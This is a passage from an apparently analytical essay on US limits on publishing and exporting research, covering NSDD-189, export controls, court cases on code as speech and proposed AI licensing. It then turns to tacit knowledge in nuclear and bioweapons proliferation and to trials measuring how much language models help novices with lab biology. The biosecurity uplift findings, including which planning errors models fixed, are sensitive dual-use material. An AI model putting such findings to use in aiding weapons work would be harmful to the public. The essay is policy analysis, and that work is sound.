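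Work that met all four criteria might still not deserve classification. The panel's example of this grey area was research on integrated circuits that led directly to manufacturing methods with possible military uses. For such work, the panel would have allowed two limits, both by written agreement. The government could bar nationals of named countries from participating directly in a project it paid for, though not from classes or buildings. It could also ask to see a manuscript when the author sent it to a publisher, and would then have 60 days to request changes. If the author refused, the university could publish anyway, although the government kept its power to classify work it had funded.

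The panel did not want officials to use the EAR or the ITAR in this grey area. But it was especially concerned about the know-how that people gain "by extended participation in U.S. research projects". It worried more about a doctoral student working with a professor than about someone reading the professor's paper, and so it partly accepted Bucy's case.

### The 1985 directive and its critics

President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), whose text appears in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification,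 and each agency must decide whether to classify the research before it awards the money.

The directive therefore leaves no grey area. A professor whose project is unclassified should face no restrictions on doing or reporting the work. If the project is classified, the professor knows from the start and can decline it, as most universities would. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone in a debate that had run since Bucy's report, but added that the test would be how the directive worked in practice.

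The directive makes an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and the laws behind the EAR and the ITAR are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned soon after the directive was issued of a loophole in it and in the accompanying memorandum to the Cabinet, presumably this clause. In practice, the export rules' own exclusion for fundamental research fills most of the gap. But BIS wrote that exclusion and could narrow it without changing the directive.

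Later officials kept the policy. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, told the Pentagon that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" when fundamental research needed control, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) calls the directive "still-current" but describes its premise, that openness is a strategic advantage, as under pressure. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) says American research "remains open" but also calls for automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects.

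The people who want change have mostly worked around NSDD-189 instead of asking the president to repeal it. Their main tool is money:

- In January 2026 the Pentagon announced new protections in the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. They include a ban on fundamental-research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies.
- In July the NSF said it would stop its funds from supporting research with organisations on US restricted-party lists. Senior researchers on its grants may not hold posts at those organisations either, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026), which welcomed the policy.
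- A bill introduced in September 2025, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, would deny federal funds for fundamental research with any Chinese university that also does defence research.

Mayer Brown also describes a proposal that Congress did not enact. It would have required universities to track some researchers on Pentagon grants after they left and to report any later work for designated foreign entities. This would have been a way to follow know-how that no licence covers.

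Some of these measures fit the directive better than others. Refusing money to a Chinese military company does not restrict other people's research. But telling an American grant-holder whom they may work with on an unclassified project looks like a restriction on the conduct of research, which the directive allows only under a statute. Congress can pass such a statute at any time, and since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless the FBI certifies that there is no risk. A president can also easily replace the directive, so its survival reflects the habits of successive administrations more than any legal protection.

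### Who gains from exchange

Carlucci's complaint about the Soviet Union is now made about China. The fullest version is in the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), which argues that collaborators see results early and learn about the failed experiments, adjustments and reasons for each choice that a paper omits. The committee therefore rejects the claim that restricting collaboration is pointless because everyone will read the results anyway. It also argues that foreign institutions would not seek collaboration so eagerly if it added nothing to the published paper.

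This is a good argument for limiting who takes part in research, but not for stopping anyone from publishing it. If anything, it makes publication look safer, since the paper is the part of the research that conveys least. The Corson panel had drawn much the same distinction.

The committee also attacks the assumption that the United States gains more from these exchanges than China does. It wants universities to prove this by naming benefits that American or allied laboratories could not have provided. Few kinds of basic research could pass that test, because scientists can seldom trace a result to one conversation. But the committee is right that nobody has shown a net gain, and the Corson panel relied on the judgement of people who knew the field.

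The evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. The House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release, counts about 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded research over two years that involved Chinese partners, more than half of them linked to China's defence research and industry. COGR reports objections that a shared byline does not show how closely people worked together, or whether they did, and that an author's listed employer may be out of date. The count shows a good deal of contact but not what information the co-authors exchanged. In a more specific case, the committee found that a University of Delaware professor on a NASA grant had also been scientific lead of a Chinese radar-satellite project, apparently at an overlapping time, but it only raises the question of whether the American work helped the satellite.

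The assumption was safer in 1982, when the United States led in most fields. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), Gregory Strouse of the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked whether exchange was still as benign as when Reagan signed NSDD-189, though he thought the directive and the newer security policies worked well together. Amanda Ferguson, a consultant to universities, told the workshop that China had overtaken the United States in highly cited papers. This supports both sides of the argument, because Chinese laboratories can now use open American results faster than Soviet ones could, but American scientists also have more to learn from China. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* leaves it to Congress to judge whether the risks of openness outweigh the benefits.

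Holding back a paper probably mattered in at least one case. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues kept results out of print around 1940 to avoid helping Germany build a bomb. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, dismissed it and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The example comes close to meeting Corson's four criteria. But the paper was withheld voluntarily by a few people who understood exactly what the result was for, whereas a licensing office would have had to spot it among thousands.

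### Private laboratories

"Classify it or leave it alone" also assumes that the government can classify the research. The executive order on classification, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It doesn't cover research that a company pays for itself and conducts without government secrets, no matter how dangerous the findings are.

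This gap hardly mattered in 1985, because the directive was about federal grants. It matters more when private companies do much of the most advanced research, as they do in AI. Companies keep some of their research secret for commercial reasons, but they can decide to publish it. The government can put a secrecy order on a patent application, but only if the inventor files one. To stop private individuals from publishing something they worked out themselves, the government needs a law that applies directly to private speech, and it has seldom tried to use one.

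### The hydrogen bomb article

The clearest such law is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some information as secret from the moment it is created. It was tested in 1979, when the government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published material and interviews. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

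Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had set a very high bar for blocking publication when it refused to stop newspapers printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country before a court could stop it. Judge Robert Warren thought the bomb article met that standard. He doubted that anyone could build a weapon from the article alone but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. The government also had a statute to rely on, which it had lacked in 1971. Warren issued an injunction in March 1979.

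The order lasted six months. In September another Wisconsin paper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. *The Progressive* then published its article. The only ruling was a trial court's decision that a judge could stop one article about one weapon. No higher court decided whether the Act's control over privately developed ideas is constitutional, and Mark and Scher note that nobody has directly tested this since.

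The case supports licensing less than it first appears to. Warren's reasoning concerned a hydrogen bomb, whose destructive power was already known. The injunction also failed in practice because others could work out the same secret from the same public sources.

### Cryptography before the courts

Cryptographers had run into export law two years earlier. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He warned that publishing or presenting papers on encryption without a licence might breach the ITAR, which then treated encryption as a munition. Academic cryptography was new, and researchers were about to present some of its founding results.

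President Carter's science adviser asked the Justice Department whether the rules were constitutional. In May 1978 the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that they were not, insofar as they required private-sector scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed themselves. The office objected that the rules gave officials too much discretion and gave authors no prompt way to get a court ruling. It left open the possibility that Congress or the State Department might write narrower rules that would be constitutional.

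This was advice inside the government, so it bound no court and gave scientists no rights they could rely on. But the government did not test the point by prosecuting an author. From 1981 the NSA asked cryptographers to send it their papers voluntarily and could suggest changes. Corson's panel thought this arrangement unlikely to suit other fields, because cryptography was unusual. *What price security?* (Corson, 1983) quotes Admiral Bobby Inman, who had run the NSA when the idea of voluntary review took shape, on the tension between technology and national security.

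### Is source code speech?

Three cases in the 1990s, all concerning encryption source code, showed that licensing a paper raises different problems from licensing a program.

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints source code for several ciphers. The department said he could export the book freely. When he asked about a diskette containing the same code, it told him the diskette was a munition. A federal judge in Washington upheld the decision on the diskette in 1996, assuming for argument's sake that source code is speech. The judge reasoned that the government was regulating how easily people abroad could encrypt messages, not what the code expressed. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without ruling on the merits, because the Commerce Department had by then taken over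 these export controls.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. The trial judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a licence on vague grounds, set no firm deadline and gave the applicant no prompt review in court.

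The majority stressed that its decision was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open the status of compiled object code. A few months later the full court agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place, so the most famous ruling that code is speech is not a precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department said a printed chapter of Junger's textbook needed no licence, but an electronic version containing the programs did. The trial court ruled against Junger because it saw source code mainly as a device. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it.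 It also said courts should consider what the code can do when they judge the government's reasons for controlling it. Because the export rules had changed again, it returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether the old licensing rule had been lawful.

*Junger* is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, but no appeals court ruling now in force bars the government from requiring a licence to export source code.

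#### How the rules changed first

The government made a concession in November 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the arms list to Commerce Department control. The new rules treated encryption software more strictly than other software, because they controlled it even when anyone could download it. They let firms export products with 56-bit keys for two years if the firms promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys.

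The rules restricted the export of encryption source code as an electronic file but not the same code in print, although the department reserved the right to control print that a machine could scan. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as books, sent them legally to Europe, scanned the pages in Norway and rebuilt the program.

In 1998 the Commerce Department relaxed its limits on encryption exports for banks and some other industries. In January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption of any strength after one review, and let people post source code online if they told the department where it was. Since 2021 they have had to give that notice only for non-standard cryptography. The court cases probably helped bring about the looser rules, but software companies had also complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and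 strong encryption was already available abroad. The 2000 rules made the pending lawsuits largely pointless before they could produce a lasting precedent.

### The 2015 proposal and gun files

In the 1980s the State Department removed from the ITAR an explicit requirement to get approval before publication, but it still believed that the rules required approval. In June 2015 it proposed to state the requirement explicitly, and described the change as a clarification. Under the proposal, technical data on the internet would not be in the public domain unless the government had authorised its release, and it would be an offence to pass on data knowing that someone else had released it without permission.

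Thousands objected, including gun owners, scientists and digital-rights lawyers, and some pointed to the Justice Department's 1978 advice. The State Department adopted other definitions from the same package in June 2016 but left this one for later. The older, vaguer text therefore still stands, and engineers cannot be sure whether posting unclassified arms data without approval is lawful.

Defense Distributed, a Texas group, was already suing over the same question. The State Department had told it in 2013 to take down files it had posted for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The trial court refused to suspend the rule during the case, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal by two votes to one. It thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the group, and did not decide whether the group was likely to win on free speech. The government settled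 in 2018, several states sued to block the settlement, and in 2020 control of most such files passed to the Commerce Department, which kept restricting them under the exception for gun files.

### A text that also does something

These cases went in different directions because source code both describes a method and lets a computer carry it out. A cryptographer can learn Bernstein's method by reading Snuffle, and a computer can compile it to encrypt messages even if no one understands the code. If courts considered only the description, the government could not require an export license for any program that people can read, but if they considered only the function, it could require one for a textbook whose printed code a scanner can read.

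Most courts since then have protected code as speech but let the government regulate what the code does. Mark and Scher cite the case of an engineer who was charged with exporting nuclear simulation software and argued that code is speech. The court let the charges stand. In such cases the government usually has to show that the rule substantially serves an important interest, a much easier test than the one in the Pentagon Papers case.

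The speaker's audience also matters. In 1978, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case about a company that had advised a French firm on making missile parts. It held that the government could control technical help closely tied to listed arms if the exporter knew what the help was for. The Supreme Court went further in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* in 2010. It upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful subjects such as resolving conflicts, but noted that people could still speak and write about the groups independently. So the First Amendment restricts the government more when it requires approval for publication than when it requires a license to teach a particular foreign recipient. The exclusions in the export rules make a similar distinction.

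### Would controls on AI research survive?

Mark and Scher apply these cases to proposals to license the release of powerful AI models and to classify AI research. Scher also helped write the draft superintelligence treaty, and both authors think the two policies are sound, so they have no reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not model weights. They compare weights to object code because nobody can discuss trillions of numbers one by one, and because the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They cite *Bernstein* as excluding object code, though the panel did not decide that. A developer could also answer that researchers exchange weights to study them, much as Bernstein's colleagues exchanged programs. A court still seems more likely to accept the comparison to object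 code, because hardly anyone learns an idea by reading weights. The same authors think that text a person produces with a model is that person's speech.

Classifying AI research would be the hardest restriction to defend in court. Mark and Scher regard it as a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage, as it did in *The Progressive*. Judge Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb does, but a court considering a paper on training methods would have to predict that someone would use it to build a dangerous system and that the system would then cause a catastrophe. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks are enough, even existential ones, and they want any statute to spell out the evidence that would justify a restraint. Labelling research as secret would not by itself stop anyone from publishing it, because the government would have to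 go to court to enforce the label, and a public trial can reveal more of the secret.

A licence for releasing models has better prospects. Mark and Scher treat it as an administrative prior restraint, which courts accept if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts might not require these safeguards at all if regulators tested only what a model can do, not what it expresses. That distinction is hard to keep, because a test for whether a model explains how to make a pathogen is a test of its words. Courts would apply strict scrutiny to such a test, requiring a compelling government interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think that preventing biological weapons could meet this standard by analogy with *Holder*, where the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. They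 are less confident that the risk of people losing control of an AI system would meet it.

Existing export licensing has few of the four safeguards. ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review, and an is-informed letter can impose a licence requirement without any public standard. The Office of Legal Counsel found similar defects in 1978, as did the Ninth Circuit panel in 1999. An agency that used the export rules to stop a company publishing a training method would therefore have a weaker legal case than one applying the new licensing law that Mark and Scher recommend.

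The draft treaty's ban on publishing prohibited research would have to meet the stricter test for classification. Ratifying the treaty would not remove that requirement, because a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot free the government from constitutional limits.

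## Does know-how travel without the people who have it?

Most of the legal argument is about papers and programs, which anyone can copy. But Bucy's task force ranked teaching above documents as a way to transfer know-how, and Corson's panel worried more about doctoral students in the laboratory than about their professors' articles. Both assumed that people learn the hard parts from each other. If so, governments can tolerate some leaks and should watch jobs, visits and training instead. But if a competent stranger can rebuild a technology from its documents, governments have to keep those documents from spreading, and one leaked file can undo years of effort.

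*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, takes its definition of tacit knowledge from the sociologists of technology Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who describe it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The distinction in brackets matters for export control because knowledge that cannot be written down can spread only with the people who have it, while knowledge that is merely unwritten can spread as soon as someone writes it down.

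### Copying a laser

The best-known study of the question is *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins. In the early 1970s he interviewed scientists at British and North American laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The device was fairly simple and descriptions were in print, but Collins found no laboratory that had got one working from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all dealt personally with someone who had already built one. Talking to a go-between who had only read about the laser did not help.

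Some of this was ordinary rivalry, since scientists would answer a competitor's questions without volunteering anything more. The builders also did not know everything that mattered. The laser worked only if a certain wire was short. People who copied the layout of a working machine got a short wire without knowing why, while those who worked from a circuit diagram often made it too long.

Collins later studied physicists in Glasgow who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals. Western laboratories had failed to reproduce it for about twenty years, but the Glasgow group succeeded after working alongside the Moscow scientists.

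Both cases concern techniques that were new or rare. Once people realise that the wire matters, someone can write that in a manual, and the next builder does not need a visit. So this kind of tacit knowledge protects a lead only for a while, much as Bucy expected of know-how in general.

### Designing a bomb and building one

The Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how easily another country could develop them. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a bomb from public information. The work began in the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, according to the National Security Archive, which has published the declassified records.

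Two of the physicists, David Dobson and Robert Selden, did most of the work. They chose the harder of the two basic designs because the easier one would have proved little. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and weapons scientists worked out what result it would have given. The laboratory concluded in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

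Selden and Dobson were sure their design would have worked. The Nuclear Museum says the design stunned civilian officials when the two presented it, but not the scientists. The museum also notes that two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique, though heavy redaction hides their objections.

The experiment is good evidence that documents can take capable people as far as a plausible bomb design. It is much weaker evidence about building a bomb, because nobody machined a part or handled any plutonium. The physicists also had help that no real newcomer would get, because whenever they proposed a test, people who had designed working bombs told them the outcome.

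MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for a 1995 paper on building nuclear weapons, which they summarised in The Independent. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, thought the hard part was producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Later designers had computer models, but they said it took years and real tests to learn when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and the experienced designers retired, the skill could fade, and states might partly "uninvent" the bomb.

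They also pointed to how long each new nuclear state had taken to build a bomb. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years after 1945. But Soviet engineers spent much of that time producing plutonium, which no drawing of a bomb could speed up, so the delay is weaker evidence than it looks. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a long but admittedly incomplete list of what a new nuclear state needs, including money, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A lack of any of these may delay such a state, just as a lack of skill may.

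### Weapons made from living things

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that the need for specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier to such weapons, because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them. When Soviet managers moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, they sent both written procedures and experienced staff, but the plant still took years to reproduce the product. Secrecy made the transfer harder by keeping apart scientists who could have helped each other.

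Ouagrham-Gormley's clearest example outside governments is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with nerve gas in 1995. It had money, laboratories and university-trained scientists, but it failed to make an effective weapon from either anthrax or botulinum toxin. She puts much of the blame for failures like these on management, because a programme can hire the right people and still waste their skills.

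Her cases are the programmes that defectors described or investigators uncovered, so they may not be typical. Most are also old. Revill and Jefferson, who wrote about tacit knowledge and biological weapons before chatbots were common, thought information technology had already partly eroded the barrier. A novice can now watch a video of a technique that once required a visit to see.

### What A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands

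In 1972 Khan, then a newly qualified metallurgist, joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam. It worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German group that was developing gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be the core of a bomb. Khan had only a limited security clearance, but he knew German and Dutch, and in 1974 the firm had him translate secret German documents on the newest machine. He also spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and within months Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto.

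A. Q. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs for two kinds of centrifuge and the names of the companies that supplied the parts. The names may have been as useful as the designs. In 1976 he took charge of a new enrichment laboratory at Kahuta.

Pakistan's engineers still had to learn how to spin thin rotors at very high speed without shaking them apart, handle a very corrosive gas, and make thousands of machines work together. Early machines often broke. Khan recruited Pakistani engineers, many of them trained abroad, and ordered rotor tubes from the Netherlands, power supplies from Britain and gas-handling equipment from Switzerland. Suppliers could sell some of this legally because control lists at the time covered complete centrifuges better than their parts.

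A. Q. Khan also wrote to former Dutch colleagues asking for missing details, which suggests that the stolen designs were not enough. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage over those letters. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

Kahuta was making highly enriched uranium by the early 1980s, perhaps six or seven years after Khan's return. Pakistan clearly saved time by using designs that Urenco's partners had spent many years developing. Nobody can say how much of that time was saved by the designs and how much by Khan himself, because they arrived together.

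His later customers come closer to a test. From the late 1980s Khan and a network of middlemen sold the same two designs abroad.

| Buyer | What the network supplied | What the buyer achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings and sample parts from 1987, then parts for about 500 of the older machines and drawings of the newer one in the mid-1990s | First enriched uranium in a linked group of 164 machines in 2006 |
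| Libya | Twenty complete machines and parts for 200 more from 1997, and later documents on a weapon design | One linked group of nine machines, which never enriched uranium. Libya gave up the programme in December 2003 |
| North Korea | About two dozen machines of both types around 2000 | Showed American visitors a plant in 2010 that it said held 2,000 centrifuges |

Libya had oil money and had ordered parts for thousands more centrifuges, but it had few engineers who could use them, and much of the equipment stayed in storage. North Korea bought less hardware but already had experienced nuclear and missile engineers. Pervez Musharraf, then president of Pakistan, wrote in his memoirs that Khan had also coached the North Koreans and let them visit secret centrifuge plants. Iran had capable engineers but little coaching, and took nearly twenty years.

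This is roughly what we would expect if skill matters more than drawings. But three countries are too few to separate the effect of teaching from that of industry, money and determination. Libya abandoned its programme under diplomatic pressure, and Iran suspended work for a time during talks with European governments. The sales do show that a buyer can own the designs, the parts and a lot of finished equipment and still have no working plant.

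### Novices, laboratories and language models

One advantage of a teacher over a document, as Bucy's task force saw, is that a pupil can ask questions. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, lets a novice do that without a teacher. Several groups have tested how much this helps in biology, where the worry is that a beginner could learn to make a pathogen.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a real laboratory, which the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, while the other 76 had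 only the internet. Everyone had a full laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions, for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was finishing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent), so the models made no detectable difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

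| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The group with models also got further on most intermediate steps, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

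Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see someone do the work. But more than half the people without models learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected novices to struggle with because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Some skills may be considered tacit only because nobody had asked beginners to learn them alone.

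Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of participants with models would finish the core tasks, and 12 per cent of those without. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The author also warns that a trial may understate a model's usefulness if participants are slow to learn how to use it, and notes that 40 per cent of participants in this trial never uploaded an image.

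#### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, challenges the obvious reading that the novices knew what to do but could not do it. It examines the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17. That step needs a computer but no manual skill.

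Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their last attempt and found that 33 had the right pieces, 29 of whom also used the right method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was up to 41 per cent. Much of the failure came from wrong advice.

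That matters for prediction, because better models can fix wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed at the bench, so a lack of hands-on skill was also an obstacle.

#### Smaller trials and computer tasks

In another laboratory trial, at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten staff members with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and five had only the internet. Three of those with the model finished at the first attempt, against one of those without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives the totals after a second attempt as four and three, although its description of the attempts adds up to only two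 for the internet group. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The trial was too small to settle anything, but its observations are useful. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

Language models help far more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult problems in virology and molecular biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts without models on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were probably getting less out of them than they could.

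*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes from the two kinds of result that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera accepts the traditional view for laboratory work, arguing that muscle memory and sensory skills matter and that people learn them from mentors. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The cell-growing result supports their view, but more than four in five people failed at virus production even with models, which supports Olvera's.

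#### What newer models may have changed

These laboratory trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved much since. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5, a 2026 model, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that it passes requests with possible dangerous uses to another model, Opus 5. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data. GPT-6 Astra did better on it than its predecessor but still fell short in places. The novices in the Active Site trial needed a related skill, for example when they had to judge by eye whether their cells were healthy.

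Bench work seems to be changing more slowly. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, covers a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory. A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would probably find a larger effect, especially on choosing materials and planning. How much larger is uncertain, and forecasters were too optimistic about the models in the first trial.

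The participants also differ from the people licensing officers worry about most, trained engineers in a well-funded programme. Such engineers already have the practical skills and need the missing steps, so they could gain more from good advice than a novice who lacks basic lab skills. In its post, METR calls for pilot studies of how AI helps experts, but says these would be much harder to run.

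### How tacit is AI research?

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so the physical barrier that slowed the novices in Massachusetts hardly applies. But researchers still need skill to judge which ideas will work at larger scale, notice early that an expensive training run is going wrong, and decide what to change. A few well-known cases give a rough idea of how fast this skill spreads.

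Published methods spread very fast, at least at small scale. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but said little about the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper on its method. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had used about $30 of computing to reproduce the basic effect in a small model that learned number puzzles. DeepSeek, a strong laboratory, had needed months when it knew little more than that such a model was possible. It had been working on related methods before o1 appeared, though, so four months is not how long it would take to start from nothing.

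Training at full scale has been harder to copy from a paper. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta did not release a model of the same size until two years later, and it did somewhat worse on many tests. With the model, Meta published a logbook of more than a hundred pages that recorded hardware failures, restarts and improvised fixes. The logbook shows that a paper leaves out a lot, but that a laboratory can write much of it down.

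People who change jobs take this craft with them. In spring 2023 three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind, two of whom had worked on Meta's LLaMA models, founded the French company Mistral. By September, about five months later, it had released a model that outperformed a Meta model almost twice its size. Bucy and Corson's panel expected this kind of transfer to matter most.

After LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023, hobbyists had the model running on laptops within about a week. But nobody could learn from the weights how Meta had trained the model, so the leak let people use it without giving them much of the skill needed to build it.

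These cases suggest that AI know-how is less tacit than laser-building was in 1970, but they are a biased sample, because people hear about quick reproductions and rarely about the teams that tried and gave up. A laboratory's computing power also affects its speed, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a slow laboratory lacks chips or skill.

### Skill that fits in a file

So far, skill has spread slowly because it was in people, who take years to train and can work in only one place at a time. If an AI system had the skill, anyone with its weights and enough computing power could run a copy that was as good as the original from the first day.

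Copies of a model perform the same, and models already hold a good deal of practical knowledge that people once got from colleagues. They also do some of the work of AI research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, researchers randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. Skill was presumably similar in both groups, so most of the gain came from the model. The study covered one narrow task with an easy measure of success and did not test choosing what to research. In biology, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can increasingly carry out some design work without a person directing each step.

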